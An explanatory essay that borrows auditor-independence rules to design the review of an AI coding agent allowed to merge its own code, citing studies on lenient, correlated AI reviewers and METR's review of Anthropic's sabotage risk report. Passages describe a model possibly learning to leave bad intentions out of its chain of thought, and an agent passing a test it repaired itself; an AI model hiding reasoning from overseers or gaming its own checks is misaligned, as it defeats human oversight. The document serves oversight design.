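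The weakest-grade rule is somewhat arbitrary because it compares grades that measure different things, such as a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence. In the calculations, the internal team outperformed an arrangement with a 2 in every column, even though the team's overall grade was lower. Averaging would be worse, since it overstated protection in 92% of the possible combinations of grades, compared with 27% for the weakest-grade rule. A rule for AI should require the reviewer to publish all three grades and explain the lowest, instead of setting one pass mark.

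Evidence with a high grade can also be incomplete. For example, an authentic, signed log can omit the changes that staff reversed. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a statement of what it covers and excludes.

### People working without AI

The security engineer could review the agent's changes without a model. She would score a 3 for shared technology on each check she repeats herself, since she has no training data or software in common with the agent. People's errors also seem less alike than models' errors, judging by the studies of voting and forecasting. People's errors are still correlated, as Knight and Leveson found, and an engineer who learned from the same textbooks as her colleagues will share some of their gaps in knowledge.

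A human reviewer's main limits are time and attention. She can't read everything a fast agent writes, and she may be tempted to ask the agent's own model to explain a confusing change. If she relies on the answer, her review is again subject to the model's blind spots. A rule that requires "human review" should therefore specify which AI tools the reviewer may use, and when. She could write down her own findings before reading any model's explanation.

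### A model from the same developer, behind an internal wall

A developer may prefer to have one of its own models do the review, with a separate department in charge. The large British audit firms have tried a similar separation between their human staff. Britain's competition authority recommended that the firms give their audit and consulting businesses separate boards, chief executives, accounts and pay, and end profit-sharing between them, according to Professional Adviser's *Big four must split audit and consultancy work says CMA*. In 2020 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, asked the four largest firms to adopt a somewhat milder version, known as operational separation.

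Under this arrangement, audit and consulting stay in one firm. The audit practice has its own board, led by someone from outside the firm's management, and publishes its own profit and loss account. Auditors may not earn rewards for passing sales to colleagues in consulting. The FRC also told the firms that audit partners shouldn't persistently take out more profit than their practice contributes. ICAS's *FRC publishes principles for operational separation of the audit practices* describes the aim as shielding auditors from "influences from the rest of the firm" that could distract them from audit quality.

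The FRC's operational separation scheme for the Big Four audit firms is voluntary, but MinterEllison's *UK regulator outlines audit reform for Big Four's operational split* notes that the FRC planned to seek legal powers to enforce it later. All four firms met the 2024 deadline, according to the FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024). ICAEW's *Big Four firms conclude operational separation transition* reports that an FRC director said audit quality at the firms had improved notably since 2020. But this is the regulator's view of its own scheme. The audit-policy group CPIA points out that the firms also made large investments and adopted new quality standards, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the separation.

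An AI developer could copy most of this. The reviewing model would belong to a department with its own budget and manager, and the coding agent's team would have no say in its instructions or training. That would protect the review from staff who want the authorization approved. It wouldn't do much about common-cause misses, because two departments of an AI developer may well be using nearly the same model, whereas two departments of an accounting firm employ different accountants. The grade for shared technology would stay at 0 or 1 however strictly the departments were separated.

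A walled-off model is most useful when access matters more than a fresh view, as when Mythos Preview checked Anthropic's draft against internal records. It shouldn't be the only check on whether the agent's code works.

### A model from another developer

Using another company's model also reduces the reviewer's tendency to favor work by models in its own family. The best direct evidence that doing so catches additional errors is thin. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment in which models looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%.

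The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors. Song also excluded one set of same-model reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and he couldn't verify the rest.

Results from realistic coding work are worse. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten leading models to judge finished code without knowing who had written it. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The lenient ones, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Pairing a lenient reviewer with a strict one would produce many disagreements but little information about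 which reviewer was right.

This seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues, whose models scored 0.99 at telling working patches from broken ones in a new conversation. The results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of broken code. Cuadron and Gupta used code that an agent had already submitted as finished, usually after testing it, whereas Khullar and colleagues chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. Mistakes that the author's own tests missed are harder to see, and they are the ones a reviewer will face in the merge decision, so the developer should plan around the lower figure.

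In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They rarely ran the code. In one task, all the models, which came from different companies, approved a faulty condition because they had read a code comment and a change description that both wrongly described it as correct. The engineer could remove the agent's comments and descriptions for one round of review and restore them for another.

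Reviewing models can also do harm when they can rewrite what they review. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writers and reviewers on 116 programming problems. Reviews improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but no reviewer improved on what Opus 4.7 wrote alone. In some reviews, the reviewer replaced a working program with one that failed. In the merge decision, the reviewing model should therefore report faults but not fix them.

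A developer also needs proof that the outside review took place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) lists what a system should establish before it counts a review as independent: that the reviewer received all the material, gave a usable answer, and ran on a different provider's model. Without these checks, a review could pass as clean even though the reviewer received only half of the file.

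### Fixed checks that use no model

A fixed check is a program that applies a written rule the same way every time. It might compare a database before and after a migration and fail the change if any record has disappeared. It shares no model with the agent, and anyone can rerun it to confirm the result. For the faults it covers, such a check can be better than any number of AI opinions.

A test checks only what someone thought to specify. If the engineer and the agent both misread the requirement that deleted accounts must stay recoverable, her test will accept the agent's mistake. A check that reads the same incomplete log as the agent will miss the same information. The engineer can reduce the risk by having someone who hasn't seen the agent's code write the tests from the original requirements.

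Written requirements matter especially when finding a bug takes specialized knowledge. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five ordinary bugs. On bugs that required knowledge of a particular business, AI reviewers from three families caught anywhere from 0% to 100% without a specification. In one case, Claude objected in all five attempts to how the code sorted its data, but missed the wrong formula and declared the code correct. The experiments were small and Claude had proposed their design, but the result is plausible because a reviewer can't know that a company rounds interest in an unusual way unless someone has written it down.

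Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much an outside check helps. Their agents worked through series of 20 coding requests, each building on the code from the previous one. The agents completed 51% of the series without an outside check, and 59% when a check reported only that a request had failed and they had one chance to repair it. Naming the failed test helped more than repeating that something was wrong. But the repairs also broke more of the code that had been working, so a repaired change needs to go through the full set of tests again.

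For the merge decision, the developer could start with fixed checks for everything it can state precisely, such as lost data or a slower response. The security engineer would then judge a sample of the remaining changes herself, and a model from another developer would search the rest for places she should check. The model's suspicions would be useful leads, but its approval should count for very little because such models accept so much wrong code.

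### When no person can check the work unaided

Suppose an AI agent rewrites 40,000 lines of database code overnight. The security engineer can't follow the change without an AI system's explanation, so she can't tell whether the explanation is right. Asking several models and accepting a unanimous answer may not solve this problem, because the models can make the same mistakes. In Kohli's tests, the nine AI judges were wrong on 9.1% of the questions on which they all agreed. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

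Choosing a weaker model that people trust more as the reviewer doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues used each model's own answers as the key for grading other models. The graders gave weaker models too much credit because they made some of the same mistakes, and gave stronger models too little because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own were wrong. A weak reviewer would therefore reject some of the agent's correct work while still approving the errors they share.

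The developer can measure this problem on faults whose answers it already knows. Some can come from the agent's past changes that staff had to reverse. The earlier example had only 12 bad changes in 400, which is too few, so the engineer would have to plant others. Suppose she assembles 100 faults, and the agent and the reviewing model each miss 20. If their misses were independent, they would miss about four of the same faults. If they miss 12 of the same faults, the formula for joint misses gives a correlation of 0.5. She should also mix in correct changes, because a reviewer that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

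Planted faults may be easier to find than the agent's natural ones, so a good result only shows that the reviewer can catch faults of the kinds tested. A bad result is more informative, because if a model misses faults that people understand, they have little reason to trust it on changes they don't understand.

The engineer can also check what the rewritten database does, even if she can't follow its 40,000 lines. The developer could run the old and new versions on copies of the same real requests and investigate every difference. This would catch many ordinary failures, but it could miss a rare failure or one designed to appear only after release.

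If a type of change has no reliable fixed check, and no reviewer has found known faults in such changes, the developer has no sound basis for letting the agent merge them alone. Keeping the human approval step wouldn't make them safe either, because the engineer would be approving something she can't judge. The developer could require the agent to split the work into pieces she can check, or limit it to changes that staff can quickly undo.

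## Rotating reviewers and imposing waiting periods

A reviewer who starts out independent may not stay that way. The security engineer deals with the agent's team every week, gets used to the agent's habits, and builds up a record of approvals that she may later have to defend. The audit rules address this by limiting how long a partner may work on one company's audit and by discouraging auditors from moving straight into top jobs there.

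### The US terms

Accounting firms rotated partners long before Enron. Under the profession's own rules, a lead partner could run an audit for seven years and return after two years away. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act cut the term to five years and extended rotation to the partner who reviews the audit's quality. The Act set no waiting period before these partners could return, so the SEC set one of five years.

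The SEC first proposed the same terms for most partners on an audit. One accounting firm replied that it would have to rotate 181 partners in 88 countries for a single client. The final rule covers fewer partners and lets some of them serve longer. Those who make important accounting decisions or deal regularly with the company's management may serve seven years and must then stay away for two. Tax and valuation specialists are exempt because they usually have little contact with management. A "relationship" partner who doesn't lead the audit is still covered, according to an SEC staff answer reproduced by PwC (2003).

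The act also imposes a waiting period of about a year. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial post at the client sooner than that, the audit firm is no longer independent and can't do the audit. The SEC exempted people who had spent ten hours or less on the audit, such as a junior employee who watched a stock count for a day. The exemption doesn't apply to the lead partner or the quality reviewer.

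Some of the guidance on these rules may soon change. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that the SEC is preparing new guidance on auditors' conflicts of interest, and the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders* says the SEC will start with its staff's published answers to common questions.

Rotation limits how familiar an auditor becomes with a client and gives a successor the chance to question what the predecessor accepted. Unlike the predecessor, the successor can object to an old practice without admitting a past mistake, but this only helps if the successor reopens the old decisions.

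### Why the US rotates partners but not firms

A successor from the same firm may be reluctant to embarrass a colleague or lose the firm a client. Some commenters therefore told the SEC that only a new firm could take a fresh look. The European Union adopted that approach with a rule, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, that generally limits a firm to ten years with one company. Guidelines from CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, describe the extensions member states may allow.

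| Who must rotate | Longest service | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| US lead partner and quality reviewer | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other US audit partners covered by the rule | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU key audit partners | 7 years, or less if a member state chooses | 3 years |
| EU audit firm | 10 years, or up to 20 after a public tender and 24 with a joint audit | 4 years |
| US audit firm | No limit | None |

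Accountancy Europe's *Audit Rotation 2022* (2022) notes that other members of an outgoing firm's network can't take over the audit either. Otherwise, a firm could hand the client to an affiliate with a different name.

Congress considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms in 2002 but asked for a study first. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, drew on survey replies from 74 of the 97 accounting firms with at least ten SEC-registered clients and from finance chiefs at 201 of 330 sampled Fortune 1000 companies. These companies had kept the same auditor for an average of 22 years, and about one in ten had kept theirs for more than 50 years.

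About 79% of the firms and companies expected a change of auditor to raise the risk of a failed audit in the early years, while the new firm was still learning the company's business. Nearly all the accounting firms expected a first-year audit to cost over 20% more than later ones. About 59% said they would probably move their best staff to other clients as the end of a term approached, and acknowledged this would make a failed audit more likely.

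The GAO concluded that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, and that regulators should first see how the new law worked. But most of its evidence was opinion from firms that stood to lose clients and companies that would have to pay. The GAO also calculated that rotation would, at worst, add 128% of the usual annual audit fee in the first year. For the large companies it checked, the audit fee was about 0.04% of operating expenses, so even that increase would be only about 0.05% of those expenses.

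Limited competition was a more serious obstacle. The four largest firms audited companies that accounted for 99% of public company sales, and many large companies would not consider any other firm. After excluding its current auditor and any firm that sold it consulting services prohibited for auditors, a company might have only one or two choices left.

The PCAOB (2011) reopened the question by requesting comments. Its chairman, James Doty, argued that a term limit might reduce the pressure on auditors to protect long relationships with clients. The board asked whether a limit should apply only to the largest audits or to relationships of more than ten years. Companies, audit committees and accounting firms objected. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the House voted 321 to 62 in July 2013 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation, but that the Senate hadn't taken up the bill.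 In February 2014, according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*, Doty said the board was no longer actively pursuing the idea.

Some researchers also doubted that firm rotation would help. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor who had studied both partner and firm rotation with two colleagues, said in Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) that there was little to gain by moving from partner rotation to firm rotation. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2020), new research on auditors' ties to clients had made a US firm rotation requirement less likely.

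### What happens when a partner rotates

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied partner rotation in China, where they could see the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. These corrections were more common in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first year. The first-year increase is consistent with the idea that a fresh look works. The last-year increase suggests that partners are also more careful when they know someone will soon review their work.

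US results are weaker. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) identified partners from companies' correspondence with the SEC. They found no change in how often accounts were wrong after a rotation, but companies discovered and announced more errors that required restating earlier accounts. New partners may therefore be better at finding old mistakes than at preventing new ones.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used PCAOB data on a large cross-section of US public companies. They found no evidence that audits got worse over a partner's term, and little sign of a benefit from a new partner's fresh look. Partners spent more hours on the audit early in their term than later, while fees rose over the term.

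These studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A correction before publication shows that an auditor objected, while an error in published accounts is rarer and may take years to be found. Accounting firms also try to smooth handovers. The SEC gave the additional partners a seven-year limit partly so that a future lead partner could spend two years learning about the client and still lead the audit for five. That preserves knowledge, but it also gives the successor two years to absorb the predecessor's opinions.

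For the merge decision, this evidence supports a careful handover more than any particular number of years. If the new engineer just takes over the queue of pending changes, the developer has gone to the trouble of rotating reviewers and probably gained very little.

### Why a new model version may not be a new reviewer

AI developers replace models often, so their AI reviewers also change often, but a new reviewer may not be independent of the previous one or of the developer. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reviewed the drafts on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 reviewed the draft on Opus 5. Anthropic also developed Mythos 5, chose it as the reviewer and wrote its instructions. A successor may share its predecessor's training data, training methods and many of its dispositions, and models in one family also tend to share errors.

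The SEC dealt with a similar problem at investment companies, where one manager may run dozens of funds. A partner can't satisfy the rotation rule by moving between funds in the same group, but may move between a fund and another business in the group. An accounting firm had argued that these businesses' financial staff and accounting systems are different from the funds', so a partner who moved from one of them to a fund would still bring a fresh look.

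Likewise, a new version of a model from the same family shouldn't count as rotation unless the developer can show that it differs in ways that matter to the review. One test is to give both versions the same set of known faults. If the new version catches many faults that the old one missed, it adds something to the review. If it only catches the same faults more reliably, it may be a better reviewer, but switching to it shouldn't count as rotation.

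Old opinions can also persist through records, as when Mythos Preview found its earlier review and largely repeated it. A model from another company might also repeat its predecessor's conclusions if it read them first. The new reviewer should see the evidence before the old opinion.

Rotation is easier with models than with accounting firms in one respect. An accounting firm can't cheaply run two full audits of one company side by side, but if the vendor still offers the outgoing model, a developer can have it and the incoming model review the same changes for a month and investigate every disagreement. The developer then doesn't lose the old model's strengths on the day the new one starts.

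The system under review also changes much faster than a company does. An auditor's knowledge of a warehouse business stays useful for years. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 between February and July 2026, so what an engineer knows about one version's weaknesses could be out of date within two months. Her knowledge of the developer's own code lasts much longer, and it is the main thing that could be lost when reviewers rotate.

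### People who get used to the agent

Rotating the people who review an agent probably does more good than rotating the models that review it. In the earlier example, 388 of the agent's 400 changes caused no trouble, so an engineer who reads them in order sees about 32 good changes for every bad one. She could easily start reading a little faster, especially with a long queue, even if nobody bribes or flatters her.

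The developer can check whether it does. It could slip known faults into her queue throughout her term and compare how many she catches in the first month and the fifth. If the rate falls, the term is too long or the workload too heavy. If it rises, she is still learning, and replacing her early would make the review worse. (The faults should be about equally hard each month, or the comparison won't mean much.)

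A new engineer who has used the same agent every day on another project brings much of the same trust. The developer should look instead for someone who has worked with other tools or has recently had to clean up after a bad change.

### Moving between AI developers and evaluators

People who test AI systems often come from the companies that build them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at Google DeepMind before he joined Britain's AI Security Institute. Such moves give evaluation organizations knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, and a long ban would deprive a small field of it.

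The SEC's principle against auditing one's own work suggests a narrower rule. Someone who helped build a model, or the tests used to approve it, shouldn't evaluate that model after changing employers, but they could evaluate another company's model immediately. If they still hold shares in their old employer, they would have to sell them or not evaluate any of that company's models, because waiting doesn't remove the financial interest.

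The Sarbanes-Oxley waiting period addresses moves from reviewer to client. An evaluator who hopes for a job at an AI developer may avoid annoying it, and one it has just hired knows which tests are weak and which former colleagues are easy to persuade.

Copying the act's penalty would be risky, though, because it falls on the audit firm. Under the same rule, an AI developer could disqualify a strict evaluator by hiring a member of its team, and there might be few other evaluators. The duty should fall on the developer instead. It could hire the team member but would have to keep them out of any job that involves preparing evidence for an authorization until the waiting period ended. Like the act, this restricts which jobs the person can do rather than whether they can move, and it doesn't rely on noncompete agreements, most of which California law doesn't enforce.

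### Waiting after an agent has worked on a test

A waiting period seems less useful when an AI agent has repaired a test that will later measure its own reliability. A year away from a client weakens a human auditor's loyalties and gives the client's staff time to change, but waiting doesn't correct a faulty test or undo a model's training.

Waiting can even make the test less useful. If the developer trains the next version on the company's code, that version may learn the repaired test and its expected answers, and could then pass without being more reliable.

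The waiting period should therefore end when the necessary work is done rather than on a fixed date. An engineer who didn't use the agent would compare the repaired test with the original requirements, run it on changes known to be good and bad, and replace any test cases the agent had seen. Until then, the reviewer wouldn't count the test as evidence. The restriction would also cover later versions of the agent, much as the EU's ban covers other members of an audit firm's network.

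An emergency repair may leave no time for this. The developer could still use the test to find faults, because a failure is worth investigating no matter who wrote the test. But it couldn't cite a pass as a reason to give the agent more authority.

### A rotation clause for the merge decision

The clause below assumes that a new version of the coding agent arrives about every two months. It covers the original authorization and the checks that continue after the agent starts merging its own changes.

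1. **Engineers.** Two engineers review the agent's authority. Each serves for at most six months and then stays away from the review for six months. Their terms start three months apart.
2. **Handover.** An incoming engineer re-examines 100 changes chosen at random from those that passed review during the predecessor's term, and every change that staff later reversed. She records her findings before she reads the predecessor's reasons, and reports any disagreement to the decision-maker.
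3. **Reviewing models.** The developer replaces the reviewing model at least once a year with a model from a different developer. A new version from the same family doesn't count. The old and new models review the same changes for one month.
4. **New versions of the agent.** An authorization covers only the version that the reviewers examined. When the developer installs a new version, engineers approve its changes until the reviewers have repeated the fixed checks and the tests with known faults.
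5. **Tests.** The reviewers don't count a pass on a test that any version of the agent wrote or changed until an engineer has verified the test without the agent's help.
6. **Jobs.** An engineer who has spent more than ten hours on the review may not prepare the agent team's evidence for the next six months. Nobody who worked on a version of the agent may review that version.
7. **Timing.** The agent's team may not choose its reviewer or bring a rotation forward. A request stays with the engineers who first received it.

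The six-month term lets an engineer see about three versions of the agent, enough to notice whether its mistakes are changing. This term is a starting point, and the developer should adjust it after measuring how many planted faults engineers catch early and late in their terms. Staggering the terms follows the SEC, which gave quality reviewers an extra year at the start so that they wouldn't all leave at the same time as the lead partners.

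The sample is 100 changes so that it will probably include a bad one if 3% of the changes that passed review were bad. At that rate, the chance that a random sample of n changes includes at least one bad change is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, or about 70% for 40 changes and 95% for 100. The new engineer still has to recognize the bad change, so her chance of finding one is lower. But her predecessor will know throughout the term that someone will check, which may be as valuable as the search itself if the Chinese results apply here.

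The rule on new versions limits the agent the most. If reviewers need two weeks for each version and versions arrive every two months, the agent can merge its own changes only about three-quarters of the time. If versions arrived every two weeks, it could never do so. A developer could install fewer versions, or use a one-day set of automated checks for minor updates and keep the full review for major ones. Someone outside the agent's team should decide which updates are minor.

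Fairness about timing matters because some reviewers are more lenient than others. Companies have sometimes looked for an auditor who would accept their preferred accounting, a practice the GAO calls "opinion shopping." A team that knows a more lenient engineer starts in March might hold back a doubtful request in February. The last rule can't stop a team from waiting to file a request, but it stops the team from withdrawing a request that one reviewer received badly and resubmitting it to another.

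The clause requires at least four qualified engineers, which a small developer may not have. The SEC exempts an accounting firm from partner rotation if it has fewer than five public audit clients and fewer than ten partners, provided that the PCAOB reviews all its relevant audits at least once every three years. A small developer could similarly keep the same engineer and pay an outsider to re-examine her work, though a review every six months would suit an AI agent better than one every three years.

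## Deciding who appoints, pays and overrules the reviewer

The rotation clause stops the agent's team from choosing its reviewer, but someone still has to choose her, pay her and decide what happens when she objects. In 2002, Congress gave most of the equivalent powers over auditors to the company's audit committee, though the company still pays the auditor.

### What the audit committee can do

Under section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the auditor reports to the committee that hires it, not to the finance chief. The committee must settle any disagreement between the auditor and the managers about the accounts. The company must also provide whatever money the committee thinks the audit needs, so managers can't weaken an audit by cutting its budget.

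The committee can let one independent member give the advance approvals that section 202 requires and report them at the next meeting. Small jobs don't need advance approval if the company did not recognize them as non-audit work when it ordered them. These jobs may total no more than 5% of what the company pays its auditor that year, and the committee must approve them before the audit ends.

The committee can't write the auditor's opinion. An auditor who thinks the accounts are wrong can say so or decline to give an opinion, and the SEC generally won't accept the accounts in either case. The company can replace the auditor, but it must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements over accounting. The old auditor then files a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's version. These disclosures make it embarrassing to fire an auditor for objecting.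 The security engineer in the merge decision has no such protection, since her manager could move her to another project without telling anyone why.

### Whether independent committees improve audits

Enron's audit committee was formally independent and asked Andersen about Andersen's own independence, but still recommended the accounts. The wider evidence is mixed. April Klein's 2002 study of large US companies in the early 1990s, *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, found fewer signs of adjusted profits where most of the committee's members were independent, but no meaningful further benefit where all of them were. Congress later required all members to be independent, and Romano counted this requirement among the four provisions she considered poorly supported.

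Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*. The auditors described audit committees as much more active and knowledgeable than before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but many also said that managers still drove the hiring and firing of auditors. This isn't very surprising, because the finance chief deals with the auditor all the time, while the committee meets every few weeks at most. The law also allows a committee to ask the finance chief for a name and then vote on it.

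A developer's committee could easily make the same mistake. The head of engineering will know which security engineers are quick and agreeable, and will be happy to suggest one. The committee should get its candidates from somebody else, perhaps the people who repair the site after an outage.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay the reviewer comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team repeated the measurements at a random sample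 of plants. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limits. This difference remained when the researchers compared the same audit firms under both systems, so the new terms changed how existing auditors behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer buy a favorable report.

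The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new payer, the random assignment or the repeat visits. Measuring a chimney's soot a second time is also easier than checking a forecast of how an AI agent will behave.

A developer with several qualified reviewers could still copy most of the package. The committee would choose the reviewer by lot, fix her hours before anyone has seen the evidence, and have a second engineer repeat a random sample of her checks. Paying her for accuracy is harder, but her results on the known faults already planted in her queue would give some basis for it. Her pay should fall as much for rejecting good changes as for passing bad ones.

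### Other people who could pay

Several groups could pay for outside audits of AI developers, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal for outside checks on the companies with the most capable models. They list insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes industries, and a levy on the whole industry. They don't pick one, because there is so little evidence, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026. (Many of them work for organizations that carry out such evaluations, or would like to. That is a reason to read the paper's case for more auditing with some care, though its argument against client payment cuts against their own convenience.)

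Insurers are the most interesting candidate to pay the auditor, since an insurer loses money if the auditor understates a risk. But it loses no more than the policy limit, and it can refuse to cover a risk. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks. An insurer would probably be a good choice to pay for audits of ordinary failures, such as lost customer data, but a poor choice for audits of catastrophes whose losses would far exceed any policy.

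An evaluator whose whole budget came from a charity would still depend on the developer for access to its models. Brundage and colleagues point out that the developer can refuse access to future models, which may tempt evaluators to soften their findings. An outside reviewer therefore needs a right of access as well as an independent income.

### What the new AI rules require

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. From 2028, they must hire an outside auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (July 2026), neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI required an outside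 auditor.

California then passed two more laws in September. The first requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" and, by 2028, to publish the criteria for choosing them (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary.

| | Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Illinois | California's SB 813 |
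|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Preferably not the developer | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays | Preferably not the developer, and never according to the result | The developer, never according to the result | The developer may, at market rates and never according to the result |
| Financial ties | The lead auditor holds no shares in the company, and others disclose theirs | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The agency must consider how a verifier manages conflicts |
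| Consulting for the same developer | Restricted | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| What follows a bad finding | The auditor publishes at least a summary | The developer publishes the report, with redactions | A court may consider the audit, but it doesn't decide the case |

Both states ban paying auditors based on their findings, but an auditor on a flat fee still has a reason to please the developer, which will choose the auditor again next year. Neither law includes the list of barred services in section 201, so a firm could apparently help a developer write its safety procedures and audit them later the same year. The Illinois auditor would have to report this as a conflict of interest, and California's agency could decide that it disqualifies a verifier.

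The auditor's power to block a release is weaker still. An Illinois auditor can report that a developer broke the law's requirements, and the lead auditor has to sign the report, but the audit provision doesn't make any release wait for a favorable one. The law also requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor checks whether it did, so the developer writes much of the standard it is audited against, and a vague framework is hard to violate.

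Illinois does better on access. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking, but the law gives it no power to withhold necessary material.

Under an earlier draft of SB 813, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to get certified and an equally strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final text, an audit is only relevant evidence. Anyone drafting an approval rule faces the same trade-off, because giving an opinion more weight makes people push harder for a favorable one.

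The second California law regulates the auditors, who must register with the state from 2029. According to the Legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not look for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary mentions neither waiting period.

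The remaining texts are voluntary. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, recommends AEF-1 as a baseline standard for evaluators of advanced AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 says that evaluators' pay shouldn't depend on results and that they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. It also lets evaluators choose their methods. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to get independent outside evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. That condition could often excuse companies from the requirement, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on such evaluations.

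On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. These resemble parts of Sarbanes-Oxley. But the accord isn't legally enforceable, so an auditor whom a company ignored would have nobody to appeal to. It probably wouldn't replace the Illinois audit, because a developer there can follow federal rules instead of the state's only if those rules require equivalent audits.

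### METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 risk report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. It asked METR, an outside organization, to review the argument. Anthropic (2025) presented this as a trial run because Opus 4 hadn't reached the capability level at which such a report would matter under company policy, so no decision under that policy depended on METR's answer.

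METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, and some of the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the threshold. METR could discuss these with staff on Slack. METR also checked the passages that Anthropic planned to withhold from the public and reported that it found the redactions reasonable on balance.

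The most valuable moment came when METR followed up on one of Anthropic's answers. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, several of them about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, which would falsely reassure people who read the reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

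The first answer was too reassuring, though nothing suggests that anyone lied. A reviewer who accepted it without following up would have passed a report with a mistake in an important place. The developer in the merge example should expect similar answers from its own staff, who will often rely on memory.

METR was much less successful at checking Anthropic's answers against other people's accounts. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

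METR's nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, though Anthropic changed nothing. METR understood the review as a check for leaked secrets and, given what it had seen, thought the arrangement reasonable. But that understanding was informal, and a less friendly developer could have tried to use the same right against a finding it disliked. METR later got better terms for its industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which participating companies had no right to approve. METR called this "a meaningful improvement," but warned that the pilot behind the report wasn't designed for robust accountability.

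An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic fixed issues in between. This made the report better, and auditors work the same way. But a reviewer who has helped to repair an argument may start to feel responsible for it. METR (2026) found a decent solution in its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It published its opinions of both the February and March versions, with an appendix on the differences. It did the same when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, where METR (2026) calls the two versions "original" and "updated".

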